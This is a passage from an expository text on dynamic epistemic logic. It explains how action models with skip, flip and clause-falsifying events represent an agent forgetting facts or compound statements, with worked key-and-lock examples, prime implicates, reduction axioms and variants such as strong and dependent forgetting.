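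Similar pairings prove two further results. First, forgetting p twice has the same effect as forgetting it once. The second round turns three copies into nine, but in each of the nine, p either keeps its original values, is true everywhere, or is false everywhere, and the first round already produced a copy of each kind. Second, forgetting p and then q has the same effect as forgetting q and then p. Both orders produce nine copies, one for each combination of an event that affects p and an event that affects q.

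Forgetting is the opposite of refinement, which can only remove possibilities. After forgetting, every old arrow has a counterpart in the unchanged copy, while new arrows may lead to possibilities that the agent had ruled out. In *Modal Logic for Simulation, Refinement, and Mutual Ignorance*, van Ditmarsch, French and colleagues (2025) call the resulting model a simulation of the old one. They study all simulations together, as the ways agents can become less informed, and observe that there are far more of these than ways to become more informed. For instance, announcing a statement in a given model has only one result, but many different models could have led to that result. Forgetting p is one simulation among many. If there are finitely many atoms and a single agent with consistent beliefs forgets them all one by one, in any order, she then considers every combination of truth values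 to be possible, and no simulation leaves her knowing less.

### Forgetting only what one knew

The three-copy action model can affect an agent who never knew p, although in ordinary English people can forget only what they once knew. Suppose an agent knows only that the two locks take different keys, so she considers two worlds possible, one where p and q are both true and one where both are false. After [‡p] she considers all four combinations possible. She still doesn't know whether p is true, but she no longer knows that the locks take different keys.

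A variant rules this out by giving all three events the precondition Kp ∨ K¬p. The agent can then forget p only if she knows whether p is true. In an S5 model, this precondition never removes a world she considers possible, because if she knows p at the actual world, she also knows it at every accessible world. So when the action can take place, it has the same effect as before.

With this restriction, relearning the fact restores everything the agent knew. Suppose she knew p and forgot it, and the caretaker now tells her that the large key fits. His announcement deletes every world where p is false, including the whole copy produced by f. The copies produced by skip and t remain. In both, every world she considers possible has the same facts as the old world it came from, because p was true at all of those old worlds. Pairing each old world with its two remaining copies gives a bisimulation,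 so every formula that was true before she forgot is true again, including formulas about her knowledge of her own knowledge. If she had known ¬p, an announcement of ¬p would restore her knowledge in the same way.

An agent who knows p and p ↔ q also knows q. Since p does not occur in q, she still knows q after forgetting p, and once she relearns p, she can infer p ↔ q from p and q. In general, whatever she knew about p in combination with other facts followed from p and something she did not forget.

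This fails if the agent has no prior knowledge. The agent who knew only that the locks take different keys could have worked out q if the caretaker had told her p. If she goes through [‡p] first, his announcement leaves her with one world where q is true and another where it is false. She has learned which key fits the office but can no longer infer which fits the cabinet.

Fernández–Duque and colleagues prove a corresponding result for forgetting that a simple or compound statement is true. The result holds on every model with a transitive accessibility relation. Transitivity matters because knowing p guarantees only that p is true at the worlds one arrow away. If p were false at a world two arrows away, the announcement would delete that world too, and some of what the agent knew about her own knowledge might change.

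The result resembles the recovery postulate for contraction, which the example of the Cleopatra novel made look doubtful. But unlike the reader of that novel, the agent with the keys still has her reasons for what she believed. Her remaining knowledge was never in doubt, and the caretaker restores exactly the fact she had forgotten.

### Two copies are enough for one agent

A smaller action model has the same effect for a single agent. It has only two events, skip and flip, which the agent cannot tell apart. Flip has the postcondition ¬p for p, so it reverses p's truth value at every world. Van Ditmarsch and Kooi use the same two events to model Bill turning the coin, with flip as the actual event. To represent forgetting, we make skip the actual event instead.

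In the example with p and q, this gives four worlds where the first construction gave six:

```
After     (u, skip): p, q       (v, skip): p, ¬q
          (u, flip): ¬p, q      (v, flip): ¬p, ¬q
```

The four worlds are the combinations of p and q that remained when we ignored the duplicates in the three-copy model. Arrows again lead from every world to every world.

The two constructions are equivalent for one agent on every model. We can pair a three-copy world with a two-copy world if both come from the same old world and agree on p. If an arrow in either model leads from a copy of w to a copy of v, the other model also has a copy of v with the same value of p, because each construction gives every old world at least one copy where p is true and at least one where it is false. The agent cannot tell copies apart, so an arrow leads to that copy of v from the paired copy of w. The pairing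 is therefore a bisimulation, so the two results satisfy the same formulas about what this agent knows.

Setting p to a fixed value and reversing its value are different changes, but the difference doesn't show in a single agent's knowledge. After t, p has the same value at every world, whereas after flip, worlds that differed on p still differ on it. In either case, an agent who can't tell which event has happened considers both copies of each old world she considered possible, and p is true in one copy and false in the other. A second agent who can tell the copies apart doesn't combine them, so what she knows about p can depend on which kind of change was made.

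### Why two agents break the equivalence

*Introspective Forgetting* also covers several agents who become ignorant and are aware of each other's ignorance. Each agent then needs her own arrows between events. Suppose Bill notices Anne forgetting p. Anne has arrows from every event to every event, as before, but Bill has arrows only from each event to itself, so he knows that skip really happened.

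Write Ka for what Anne knows and Kb for what Bill knows. Anne knows that the large key fits her office. Bill does not know which key fits, and Anne knows that he doesn't. Two worlds represent this, with u as the actual one:

| World | p | Anne considers possible | Bill considers possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| u, actual | true | u | u, v |
| v | false | v | u, v |

Updating with skip, t and f gives six worlds. Anne's arrows lead from each copy of u to all copies of u, and from each copy of v to all copies of v. Bill's arrows connect u and v, as before, but only between copies made by the same action.

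| New world | p | Anne considers possible | Bill considers possible | What Bill knows about p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (u, skip), actual | true | (u, skip), (u, t), (u, f) | (u, skip), (v, skip) | neither p nor ¬p |
| (v, skip) | false | (v, skip), (v, t), (v, f) | (u, skip), (v, skip) | neither p nor ¬p |
| (u, t) | true | (u, skip), (u, t), (u, f) | (u, t), (v, t) | p |
| (v, t) | true | (v, skip), (v, t), (v, f) | (u, t), (v, t) | p |
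| (u, f) | false | (u, skip), (u, t), (u, f) | (u, f), (v, f) | ¬p |
| (v, f) | false | (v, skip), (v, t), (v, f) | (u, f), (v, f) | ¬p |

At the actual world, Anne has forgotten p, as intended, and Bill still doesn't know whether p is true. But Anne also considers (u, t) possible, where Bill knows p, and (u, f), where he knows ¬p. She used to know that Bill didn't know which key fits, and now she thinks he might know.

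The flipping version gives four worlds:

| New world | p | Anne considers possible | Bill considers possible | What Bill knows about p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (u, skip), actual | true | (u, skip), (u, flip) | (u, skip), (v, skip) | neither p nor ¬p |
| (v, skip) | false | (v, skip), (v, flip) | (u, skip), (v, skip) | neither p nor ¬p |
| (u, flip) | false | (u, skip), (u, flip) | (u, flip), (v, flip) | neither p nor ¬p |
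| (v, flip) | true | (v, skip), (v, flip) | (u, flip), (v, flip) | neither p nor ¬p |

After the flipping update, Anne has again forgotten p, but Bill is ignorant of p at every world, so she still knows that he doesn't know p. At the actual world, the formula ¬Ka¬Kb p, "Anne considers it possible that Bill knows p", is true after the three-copy update and false after the flipping update. The two resulting models are therefore not bisimilar.

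The reduction axioms show that this does not depend on the example. Bill's arrows from t lead only to t, so his knowledge there obeys a simple axiom, and the same holds for flip:

- [t]Kb p ↔ Kb[t]p ↔ Kb⊤, which is always true
- [flip]Kb p ↔ Kb[flip]p ↔ Kb¬p

By the first line, Bill knows p at every world that t produces. If Anne's beliefs are consistent, she always considers such a world possible after three-copy forgetting, so she can never know that Bill is ignorant of p. By the second line, flip only swaps knowing p and knowing ¬p, so it doesn't change whether Bill knows one of them. After the flipping version, Anne therefore still knows whatever she knew about *whether* Bill knows which key fits.

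The two events can be read as changes to the office lock, which explains the difference. If Bill sees someone change the lock so that the large key fits, he learns that it fits. If he doesn't know which key fits and sees someone change the lock to take the other one, he still doesn't know. When Anne forgets, she considers it possible that one of these changes has happened, and she draws the corresponding conclusion about what Bill knows. Since t and f change facts, the action model fits an agent who suspects that someone has changed the lock just as well as one who has forgotten. It also leaves Anne with perfect recall, meaning that she never loses a distinction she could once draw.

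Anne must lose some of her knowledge about Bill. Suppose that Bill knew p and that Anne knew this. If she still knew that he knows p, she could infer p, because knowledge is always true, and she would not have forgotten it. But under both constructions she can still know that he knows which key fits, so she can go and ask him. If she knew instead that he was ignorant, only the flipping version lets her keep that knowledge. That version is therefore the better model when others notice the forgetting, since forgetting which key opens her office gives Anne no reason to think that Bill might have found out.

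The equivalence fails only because Bill can tell the copies apart. If he forgot p together with Anne and could not distinguish the events either, the pairing used for one agent would work for both, and the two constructions would be equivalent again.

They also agree if Bill doesn't notice that Anne is forgetting. We can model this by adding an event, idle, in which nothing happens and both agents know it. Bill's arrows from all the other events now lead only to idle. His opinion about the keys stays the same in every event Anne considers possible, so she still knows that he is ignorant. But Bill now wrongly believes that Anne knows which key fits, so the model no longer satisfies S5, just as when she looked at the coin without his noticing.

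## How can an agent forget a compound statement?

An atom can be false in only one way, so the three-copy action model involves no choice about how to make it false. But a compound statement can often be false in several ways. Suppose the agent knows that the large key fits the office door (p) and that the small key fits the cabinet (q), and then forgets whether both are true. She must now consider possible a world where p ∧ q is false. In that world, either key or both might fail to fit. Neither the statement p ∧ q nor anything she knows determines which.

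An agent could forget p ∧ q by forgetting p and then q, but she would then know nothing about either fact, although losing one would have been enough. Fernández–Duque and colleagues look for smaller changes. They break the statement into clauses and make one clause false in a copy of the worlds the agent considers possible. They have no grounds for preferring one clause to another, so they count something as a consequence of forgetting only if it holds whichever clause is made false.

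### Prime implicates

A literal is an atom or a negated atom, and a clause is a disjunction of literals. The prime implicates of a statement π are the clauses that follow from π but would no longer follow if any one of their literals were removed. Clauses that are always true, such as p ∨ ¬p, do not count. For example, the prime implicates of p ∧ q are p and q. Clauses such as p ∨ q, p ∨ ¬q and q ∨ r also follow from p ∧ q, but they only weaken p or q by adding a literal.

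| π | Prime implicates of π | Prime implicates of ¬π |
|---|---|---|
| p | p | ¬p |
| p ∧ q | p and q | ¬p ∨ ¬q |
| p ∨ q | p ∨ q | ¬p and ¬q |
| p → q | ¬p ∨ q | p and ¬q |
| p ↔ q | ¬p ∨ q and p ∨ ¬q | p ∨ q and ¬p ∨ ¬q |

*Prime Implicates and Prime Implicants* (Bienvenu, 2014) lists the properties that make the prime implicates of a statement π a good summary of it. There are finitely many of them, every clause that follows from π follows from one of them, and together they are equivalent to π. To see why they imply π, write π as a conjunction of clauses. Each clause follows from π, so it either is a prime implicate or can be shortened to one. The prime implicates therefore imply every clause in the conjunction, and so they imply π. Because of the equivalence, π is false exactly when at least one of its prime implicates is false.

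Equivalent statements have the same consequences and therefore the same prime implicates, so an agent forgets them in the same way. An arbitrary list of clauses would not guarantee this. The statement (p ∨ q) ∧ (¬p ∨ q) is equivalent to q, so its only prime implicate is q. If we instead used the clauses as written and made p ∨ q false, both atoms would become false, and an agent who was supposed to forget only about the cabinet could also lose her knowledge of the office key.

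### Why one false clause is enough

If a statement has n prime implicates, there are 2ⁿ − 1 ways to choose which of them to make false. Many of these choices remove more than necessary, and some are impossible. A clause is false only when all its literals are false. For p ↔ q, the clause ¬p ∨ q is false only when p is true and q is false, and p ∨ ¬q is false only when p is false and q is true, so they can't both be false in the same world. Fernández–Duque and colleagues therefore make only one clause false at a time.

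This also keeps the number of altered atoms small. As Bienvenu explains, the negation of a prime implicate of π is a prime implicant of ¬π, one of the weakest conjunctions of literals that imply ¬π. For example, to make p → q false, we set p to true and q to false. If we set only one of them, p → q would still be true at some worlds. The change may therefore be larger than a particular world requires, but no smaller change of this kind works at every world.

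The change has to work at every world the agent considers possible, because she copies all of them. She could instead add a single world where the clause is false, but someone would then have to choose a truth value for every other atom there. In a full copy, the other atoms keep their values.

### The definition of forgetting whether

To make the agent forget whether π is true, choose a clause C from the prime implicates of π and a clause D from the prime implicates of ¬π. The new model contains three copies of the old one:

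- In the *skip* copy, every atom keeps its truth value.
- In the *f* copy, C is false at every world, so π is false there.
- In the *t* copy, D is false at every world, so ¬π is false and π is true there.

Atoms not in the chosen clause keep their values. The arrows and the actual world are the same as in the model for forgetting a single fact p, which is the special case where C = p and D = ¬p.

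[‡π]φ is true at w if and only if φ is true at (w, skip) for every choice of C and D.

Forgetting a compound statement is thus a non-deterministic action. Van Ditmarsch and Kooi treat all such actions the same way, so φ holds after "one update or the other" if and only if it holds after each of them. The agent is not in doubt about which clauses are involved, because no arrow leads from the result of one choice to the result of another.

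Whatever the choice, the agent no longer knows whether π is true, if π is neither a tautology nor a contradiction and her beliefs were consistent. If she considered v possible, she now considers both (v, f), where π is false, and (v, t), where π is true, possible. In a serial model she is also aware of her ignorance, as she is after forgetting a single fact.

### Forgetting "p and q"

In this example, the agent knows both p and q and considers only one world, u, possible. The prime implicates of p ∧ q are p and q, so C can be either one. The negation has only one prime implicate, ¬p ∨ ¬q, so D is the same in both cases, and making D false sets both atoms to true.

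```
Before       u: p, q

After
C is p       (u, skip): p, q     (u, f): ¬p, q     (u, t): p, q
C is q       (u, skip): p, q     (u, f): p, ¬q     (u, t): p, q
```

Each line below "After" is a complete model with arrows from every world to every world. If C is p, she has lost p but still knows q, and if C is q, she has lost q but still knows p. So [‡(p ∧ q)](Kp ∨ Kq) is true at u, which means she is sure to keep one of the two facts. But [‡(p ∧ q)]Kp and [‡(p ∧ q)]Kq are both false, because nothing guarantees which one she keeps.

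The result holds for every agent who knows p ∧ q, however many worlds she considers possible. Suppose C is p. At every skip world she considers possible, q is true because she knew it before the action. At the f worlds, q keeps its old value because it does not occur in C. At the t worlds, the action makes q true. She therefore still knows q. The case where C is q is the same with the atoms exchanged. The proof requires the same clause to be made false throughout the copy. If the action made p false at one world and q false at another, she might know neither.

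Neither model contains a world where both p and q are false, so when she forgets that each key has its own lock, she never suspects that she has swapped the keys. This result depends on the choice of atoms, as it did when she forgot a single fact. Suppose we again use the atoms p and r, where r means that the two locks take different keys. For this agent, p ∧ q and p ∧ r are equivalent, but the prime implicates are now p and r. If she loses p and keeps r, she adds the world where the keys are swapped. Prime implicates make the result independent of how we write a statement in a given set of atoms, but not of which atoms we choose.

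### Forgetting "if p then q"

For p → q the choice lies on the other side. Its only prime implicate is ¬p ∨ q, but its negation has two, p and ¬q. The same agent, who knows p, q and therefore p → q, can end up in either of these models:

```
Before       u: p, q

After
D is p       (u, skip): p, q     (u, f): p, ¬q     (u, t): ¬p, q
D is ¬q      (u, skip): p, q     (u, f): p, ¬q     (u, t): p, q
```

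In both cases, she considers it possible that p is true and q is false, so she no longer knows p → q. If D is ¬q, she still knows p. If D is p, she no longer knows p or q individually, only p ∨ q.

It is hard to see this second loss as a minimal change. The t copy is there to provide a world where π is true in case the agent knew ¬π. This agent knew π, so the skip copy already contains such a world, and the t copy only adds to what she forgets. The construction has to work whether she knew π or ¬π, so it always includes the t copy.

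Fernández–Duque and colleagues use a different model to show that the choice of D can matter even when it makes no difference to her knowledge of the facts. In their example, the actual world u, where p and q are both true, has arrows to itself and to a world v where p is false, but no arrow leads from v back to u. After she forgets whether p → q, the models for the two choices differ in what she thinks she might know:

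- If D is p, then p is false and q is true at (u, t), and an arrow leads from there to (u, skip). She therefore considers it possible that p is false and q true while, as far as she can tell, both might be true.
- If D is ¬q, every world where p is false and q is true is a copy of v, and no arrow leads from there to a world where both atoms are true. She rules out the situation just described.

Since a formula distinguishes the two models, they are not bisimilar.

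### Forgetting what one did not know

As with a single atom, the action can also affect an agent who did not know whether π was true. Suppose she knows that the small key fits the cabinet and has no idea whether the large one fits the office. She considers two worlds possible and knows neither p ∧ q nor its negation. These are the possible results of forgetting whether p ∧ q:

```
Before       u: p, q             v: ¬p, q

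After
C is p       (u, skip): p, q     (v, skip): ¬p, q
             (u, f):    ¬p, q    (v, f):    ¬p, q
             (u, t):    p, q     (v, t):    p, q

C is q       (u, skip): p, q     (v, skip): ¬p, q
             (u, f):    p, ¬q    (v, f):    ¬p, ¬q
             (u, t):    p, q     (v, t):    p, q
```

If C is p, the new worlds only repeat combinations she already considered possible, and the model is bisimilar to the old one. If C is q, she considers all four combinations possible and has lost her knowledge about the cabinet. She was already ignorant of p ∧ q, but her ignorance previously concerned only the office key.

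In the model with no arrow from v to u, both choices of C make a difference. Fernández–Duque and colleagues start again from an agent at u who knows neither p ∧ q nor its negation. If C is q, she now considers it possible that p is true and q false, which she had ruled out. If C is p, the new world (u, f) makes p false and q true and has an arrow to (u, skip), where both are true. Before the action, p was false only at v, which had no arrow to u. They describe such changes as giving the agent "new reasons" not to know the statement's truth value.

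The precondition Kπ ∨ K¬π, the counterpart of the one for single atoms, would rule out all these cases.

### Tautologies and contradictions

A tautology has no prime implicates, because only tautological clauses follow from it and the definition excludes those, so there is no clause C to make false. The definition of [‡π]φ requires φ to be true for every choice of C and D, and when there are no choices, any φ meets this requirement. So [‡(p ∨ ¬p)]φ is always true, even if φ is ⊥, just as any φ holds after a false public announcement.

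The same is true of a contradiction, because its negation is a tautology and supplies no clause D. So an agent cannot forget the truth value of a logical truth or a logical falsehood. This is the right result, since no Kripke model can represent an agent who is ignorant of a logical truth.

### The action models

Each choice of C and D corresponds to an action model like the one for a single atom. It has the same events, skip, f and t, again without real preconditions, and differs only in what f and t change. The postcondition of f for an atom a depends on how a occurs in C:

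- If C contains a, then a becomes false.
- If C contains ¬a, then a becomes true.
- If C contains neither, a keeps its truth value.

The postconditions of t follow the same rule with D in place of C. For p ∧ q, this gives two action models:

| Choice of C | skip | f | t |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | no change | p becomes false | p and q become true |
| q | no change | q becomes false | p and q become true |

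Fernández–Duque and colleagues first define the copies directly, then prove that product update with these action models gives an isomorphic result. Isomorphism is stronger than bisimilarity because the two models match world for world and arrow for arrow. The proof pairs each world in a copy with the result of the corresponding event at the same old world. The arrows match because all three events are accessible from one another, so two new worlds have an arrow between them exactly when their old worlds did. The atoms match because the postconditions use the same rule for making a clause false.

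### A complete proof system

Because of this match, the reduction axioms for action models also apply to forgetting. For a fixed choice of C and D, write [skip]φ, [f]φ and [t]φ for "φ is true at this world's copy under that event", and let e stand for any of the three. One new axiom breaks forgetting down into its possible choices:

- [‡π]φ ↔ the conjunction of [skip]φ for all choices of C and D

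The axioms for negation, "and" and knowledge are the same as for a single atom, with [skip] in place of [‡p], and skip still changes no atom. What f and t do to an atom now depends on the chosen clauses:

- [f]a ↔ ⊥ if C contains a, [f]a ↔ ⊤ if C contains ¬a, and [f]a ↔ a otherwise; likewise for t and D

The axiom for negation holds for each event but not for [‡π] itself. For example, an agent who knew both p and q may or may not still know q after forgetting whether p ∧ q.

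The axioms allow us to calculate exactly when an agent is sure to keep one of the two facts. If C is p, the axiom for knowledge, [skip]Kφ ↔ K([skip]φ ∧ [f]φ ∧ [t]φ), gives:

[skip]Kq ↔ K(q ∧ q ∧ ⊤) ↔ Kq

[skip]Kp ↔ K(p ∧ ⊥ ∧ ⊤) ↔ K⊥

For this choice, [skip](Kp ∨ Kq) is therefore equivalent to K⊥ ∨ Kq, which is simply Kq, because an agent with inconsistent beliefs believes q along with everything else. If C is q, the same calculation gives Kp. The new axiom joins the two cases:

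[‡(p ∧ q)](Kp ∨ Kq) ↔ (Kp ∧ Kq) ↔ K(p ∧ q)

So she is guaranteed to know at least one of p and q afterwards if and only if she knew both before. The agent who knew only about the cabinet could end up knowing neither.

Fernández-Duque and colleagues prove that adding these axioms to any of six logics of knowledge gives a sound and complete system. The weakest, K (which shares its name with the knowledge operator), places no conditions on accessibility. T requires knowledge to be true. K4 requires agents who know something to know that they know it, and K5 requires agents who don't know something to know that they don't. S4 combines the requirements of T and K4, and S5 combines all three. For each logic, a formula about knowledge and forgetting is provable if and only if it is true at every world of every model that meets the logic's conditions.

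The completeness proof uses the new axiom to replace every [‡π] with statements about particular events, which the reduction axioms then remove in the usual way. To replace equivalent formulas within the scope of an event, the system also needs two standard principles: [e](φ → ψ) implies [e]φ → [e]ψ, and if φ is provable, so is [e]φ. The same reduction works for KD45, which is not among the six logics, because the action models preserve its conditions too.

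The translation can be very long. The statement (p₁ ∧ q₁) ∨ … ∨ (pₙ ∧ qₙ) has 2ⁿ prime implicates, one for each way of choosing an atom from every pair, and its negation has n. With ten pairs, there are 2¹⁰ × 10 = 10,240 choices of C and D, so the new axiom turns a single statement about forgetting into a conjunction of 10,240 parts.

### Statements about knowledge

Here π must be a factual statement. The agent can forget whether both keys fit, but not whether Bill knows that they do. Extending the method would first require a definition of prime implicates for formulas that contain K, and Bienvenu shows that this definition must be chosen carefully. If clauses cannot contain "and" and can negate only atoms, some formulas are not equivalent to any conjunction of clauses. Under three less restrictive definitions, K(p ∧ q) has infinitely many prime implicates, including clauses that seem irrelevant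 to it. Only one of the definitions Bienvenu compares preserves all the desired properties. It treats any formula that begins with K, or with the corresponding operator for possibility, as a single literal, regardless of what the operator applies to, so the only prime implicate of K(p ∧ q) is K(p ∧ q) itself.

That definition would supply the clauses but not a way to make them false. A postcondition can set p to false, but it cannot set "Bill knows p" to false, because whether Bill knows p depends on which worlds are accessible to him. The copy would need new arrows for Bill, and perhaps new worlds for those arrows to reach. Fernández-Duque and colleagues leave forgetting about one's own or other people's knowledge to future work.

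## What changes when forgetting is defined differently?

After an agent forgets whether π is true, she knows neither π nor ¬π, whichever she knew before. Fernández–Duque and colleagues define four other kinds of forgetting. All four keep an unchanged copy of the model but differ in what they add to it. Here C is again a prime implicate of π, and D a prime implicate of ¬π.

| Action | Copies added |
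|---|---|
| Forgetting whether, [‡π] | one where C is false and one where D is false |
| Forgetting that, [†π] | one where C is false |
| Conditional forgetting, [†′π] | one where C is false if the agent knows π, otherwise none |
| Strong forgetting, [‡*π] | one for each prime implicate of π and of ¬π |
| Dependent forgetting | one where π is false and one where ¬π is false, with the clauses chosen separately at each world |

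### Forgetting that a statement is true

The formula [†π]φ is true at w if and only if φ is true at (w, skip) for every choice of C. The action model has only the events skip and f, so the axiom for knowledge shortens to [skip]Kφ ↔ K([skip]φ ∧ [f]φ).

Forgetting that p differs most clearly from forgetting whether p when the agent knows that p is false. Suppose p means that the large key fits the office door, and she knows that it doesn't. Forgetting whether p adds a world where the key fits, so she loses this knowledge. She keeps it after forgetting that p, which only adds another world where the key doesn't fit. K¬p → [†p]K¬p, the formula for forgetting that, is therefore always true, while K¬p → [‡p]K¬p, the formula for forgetting whether, is false for any agent who consistently knows ¬p.

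The simpler action also avoids an unnecessary loss. When an agent who knew both p and q forgot whether p → q, one of the two possible outcomes also cost her p, because of the copy added in case she had known the negation. [†(p → q)] leaves out that copy:

```
Before       u: p, q

After        (u, skip): p, q     (u, f): p, ¬q
```

She no longer knows p → q, but she still knows p.

An agent still cannot forget a tautology, because it has no prime implicates. She can "forget" a contradiction, but this has no effect, because its only prime implicate is the empty clause. That clause contains no literals and is already false everywhere, so the added copy is identical to the original.

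### Forgetting π and then ¬π

One might expect forgetting whether π to be the same as forgetting that π and then forgetting that ¬π. For a single atom it is, but Fernández–Duque and colleagues give a counterexample for compound statements. Let π be ¬p ∨ ¬q, "at least one key doesn't fit its lock", and suppose the agent knows that p and q are both false, because the keys are the other way round. The only way to make π false is to make both atoms true. Its negation is equivalent to p ∧ q, so D can be p or q. Leaving out duplicates, the agent ends up with these possibilities:

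| Action | Worlds she considers possible |
|---|---|
| [‡π] | (¬p, ¬q), (p, q) |
| [†π], then [†¬π] with D = p | (¬p, ¬q), (p, q), (¬p, q) |
| [†π], then [†¬π] with D = q | (¬p, ¬q), (p, q), (p, ¬q) |

After [‡π], she still knows that p ↔ q, meaning that the two locks take different keys. After the two separate steps, she thinks one key might open both, because the second step also copies the world that the first step added. Both p and q are true in that world, so making one of them false there leaves the other true. [‡π] copies only the original world, where both atoms were already false.

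The order of the steps matters too. If the agent starts by forgetting that ¬π, making p or q false changes nothing, because both are already false. Forgetting that π then adds the world where both are true, which gives the same result as [‡π].

### Why relearning restores what was lost

The recovery result that Fernández–Duque and colleagues prove for [†π] on transitive models covers every formula φ about facts and knowledge:

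(Kπ ∧ φ) → [†π][π!]φ

If φ is true and the agent knows π, then φ is also true after she forgets π and then hears it announced.

If π is not a tautology, forgetting π and then relearning it from an announcement produces the same model as the announcement alone. π is false throughout the f copy, because C is false there and C follows from π. The announcement therefore deletes that entire copy, along with the worlds in the skip copy where π was already false. This leaves exactly the old model without its ¬π-worlds. So [†π][π!]φ ↔ [π!]φ is true on every model, whatever the agent knew.

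Second, on a transitive model, announcing something the agent already knows changes nothing. Every world she can reach from w by following arrows is also accessible from w in one step, so if Kπ holds at w, π is true at all of them. The announcement therefore deletes none of these worlds, and the truth of φ at w depends only on them and on w. If π is false at w, as it can be for a believer, nobody can truthfully announce it, and [π!]φ is true by definition.

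The second step fails without transitivity. Suppose every world has an arrow to itself, and arrows also lead from w to v and from v to x, but not from w to x. Suppose also that p is false only at x. At w the agent knows p but doesn't know that she knows it, because at v she considers x possible. Announcing p deletes x, so she now knows that she knows p, and her earlier ignorance of her own knowledge does not come back.

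Forgetting whether lacks this form of recovery. The agent who knew p and q also lost p when she forgot whether p → q. If someone tells her that p → q is true, she can exclude the world where p is true and q is false, but not the added world where p is false and q is true. She has then relearned exactly what she forgot, but still doesn't know which key fits the office.

### Forgetting only if there is something to forget

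Applying [†π] can still affect an agent who did not know π. In an example from Fernández-Duque and colleagues, the agent considers only one world possible, in which p is true and q is false. In terms of the keys, she knows that the large one opens both locks. She does not know p ∧ q, since she knows it is false. But if C is p, [†(p ∧ q)] adds a world where both atoms are false, so she forgets which key opens the office. This violates vacuity, the AGM principle that giving up something one doesn't believe changes nothing.

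Conditional forgetting checks first:

- If Kπ is true at w, then [†′π]φ is true at w if and only if [†π]φ is.
- If Kπ is false at w, then [†′π]φ is true at w if and only if φ is.

The first line preserves the restricted recovery result, which concerns only agents who knew π. The second makes vacuity, ¬Kπ → (φ ↔ [†′π]φ), true by definition, even when φ is about the agent's knowledge of her own knowledge. Conditional forgetting can always take place, but it changes nothing if the agent does not know π. If knowing π were a precondition instead, the action could not take place when she did not know π, and any φ would count as true after it.

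No new axioms for its interaction with knowledge are necessary, because [†′π] can be defined in terms of [†π]:

[†′π]φ ↔ (¬Kπ ∧ φ) ∨ (Kπ ∧ [†π]φ)

Fernández–Duque and colleagues note that a conditional version of *forgetting whether* would have to distinguish three cases, but they do not work it out. The obvious definition applies [†π] if the agent knows π, applies [†¬π] if she knows ¬π, and changes nothing if she knows neither. If π is neither a tautology nor a contradiction, an agent with consistent knowledge would not know whether π afterwards. This definition would satisfy vacuity, and an agent who forgot whether p → q would no longer lose p for no reason. For an agent whose knowledge is true and introspective, it seems a better account of *forgetting whether* than [‡π].

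### One large model or many small ones

[‡π] considers each choice of clauses in a separate model. Strong forgetting puts them all into one. For p ∧ q, it adds a copy where p is false, a copy where q is false and a copy where both are true:

```
Before       u: p, q

After        (u, skip): p, q           (u, p false): ¬p, q
             (u, q false): p, ¬q       (u, both true): p, q
```

The agent has now lost both facts. On serial models, [‡*(p ∧ q)](¬Kp ∧ ¬Kq) is always true, whereas after [‡(p ∧ q)] an agent who knew both facts always still knows one of them. Even after strong forgetting, she still knows p ∨ q, so she can rule out that she has swapped the keys. She could not rule this out if she had forgotten p and then q as separate atoms.

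The two actions agree on which factual statements the agent is certain to still know. If φ is factual and π is neither a tautology nor a contradiction, then [‡*π]Kφ ↔ [‡π]Kφ. The agent is certain to know φ after [‡π] only if she knows it whichever clauses are chosen, so φ must be true in every copy that any choice could add. Strong forgetting, [‡*π], adds exactly these copies. The actions can differ on statements such as Kp ∨ Kq, which can be true after every choice because Kp holds after some choices and Kq after others.

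Strong forgetting is also easier to calculate. Fernández–Duque and colleagues point out that it produces a single model, which may be exponentially larger than the original, whereas forgetting whether, [‡π], may require exponentially many models. For the statement with ten pairs of atoms, (p₁ ∧ q₁) ∨ … ∨ (p₁₀ ∧ q₁₀), strong forgetting produces one model with 1 + 1,024 + 10 = 1,035 copies, while forgetting whether produces 10,240 models with 30,720 copies in all.

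The single model is enough if we only want to know which facts an agent will reliably remember. But it represents our uncertainty about what she will forget as if it were her own uncertainty about the facts. Someone who forgets that both keys fit usually still remembers something about one of them, and only the many small models can represent this.

### A different clause at each world

In the definitions so far, a copy that makes p false makes it false at every world. In dependent forgetting, the agent may forget π "for a different reason" at each world. One function assigns each world a prime implicate of π, which the first added copy makes false there, and another assigns each world a prime implicate of ¬π, which the second added copy makes false there. A formula counts as true after the action if it is true for every pair of these functions.

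Fernández–Duque and colleagues illustrate the difference with two worlds, u and v, that both make p and q true and have arrows in all directions. Suppose the agent forgets whether p ∧ q, and the first function chooses p at u and q at v:

```
Before       u: p, q               v: p, q

After        (u, skip): p, q       (v, skip): p, q
             (u, f): ¬p, q         (v, f): p, ¬q
             (u, t): p, q          (v, t): p, q
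```

The agent now knows neither p nor q. The formula K(p ∧ q) → [‡(p ∧ q)](Kp ∨ Kq) is therefore not always true for dependent forgetting, although it is always true for ordinary forgetting whether.

No event in an action model can make this change to the f copy. An event applies the same postconditions at every world, and postconditions are formulas. Making p false at u but not at v would therefore require a formula that is true at one of these worlds and false at the other, and there is none. Using two events, one that makes p false and one that makes q false, would give strong forgetting instead, because both events would happen at both worlds.

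A deeper problem is that whether the agent can lose both p and q depends on how many copies of the same world the model contains, although this makes no difference to what she knows beforehand. The two-world model before the action is bisimilar to a model with a single world where p and q are true. In the single-world model, the function can choose only one clause, so she always keeps her knowledge of at least one of p and q.

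The formula "after dependent forgetting of p ∧ q, she knows p or she knows q" distinguishes some bisimilar models. No formula about only facts and knowledge can do this, so none is equivalent to it. Reduction axioms therefore cannot eliminate dependent forgetting, and a complete proof system would need another method or a richer language.

Fernández–Duque and colleagues leave the axiomatisation open and suggest that restrictions on the functions might make the action-model axioms usable. One such restriction could require a formula to determine the choice. Let r be "the office is on the second floor". An event f with postconditions p ∧ ¬r for p and q ∧ r for q makes p false where r is true and q false where r is false. An agent who is unsure about r could then lose both facts, but duplicating a world would make no difference. No later work appears to have axiomatised either the original or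 a restricted version.

### Forgetting whether someone knew

Like [‡π], these variants are limited to factual statements. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues, in their work on simulations, describe the 2015 paper as dealing with arbitrary modal formulas, but the paper's definitions exclude them. *Public and Secret Forgetting of Propositional Formulas* (Nepomuceno-Fernández, Sarrión-Morrillo and colleagues, 2015) is also limited to factual statements, as its title indicates.

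Forgetting about one's own knowledge is hard to model partly because of the logic. An agent with S5 knowledge always knows whether she knows p, so no action can make her forget whether she knows it unless the model gives up introspection.

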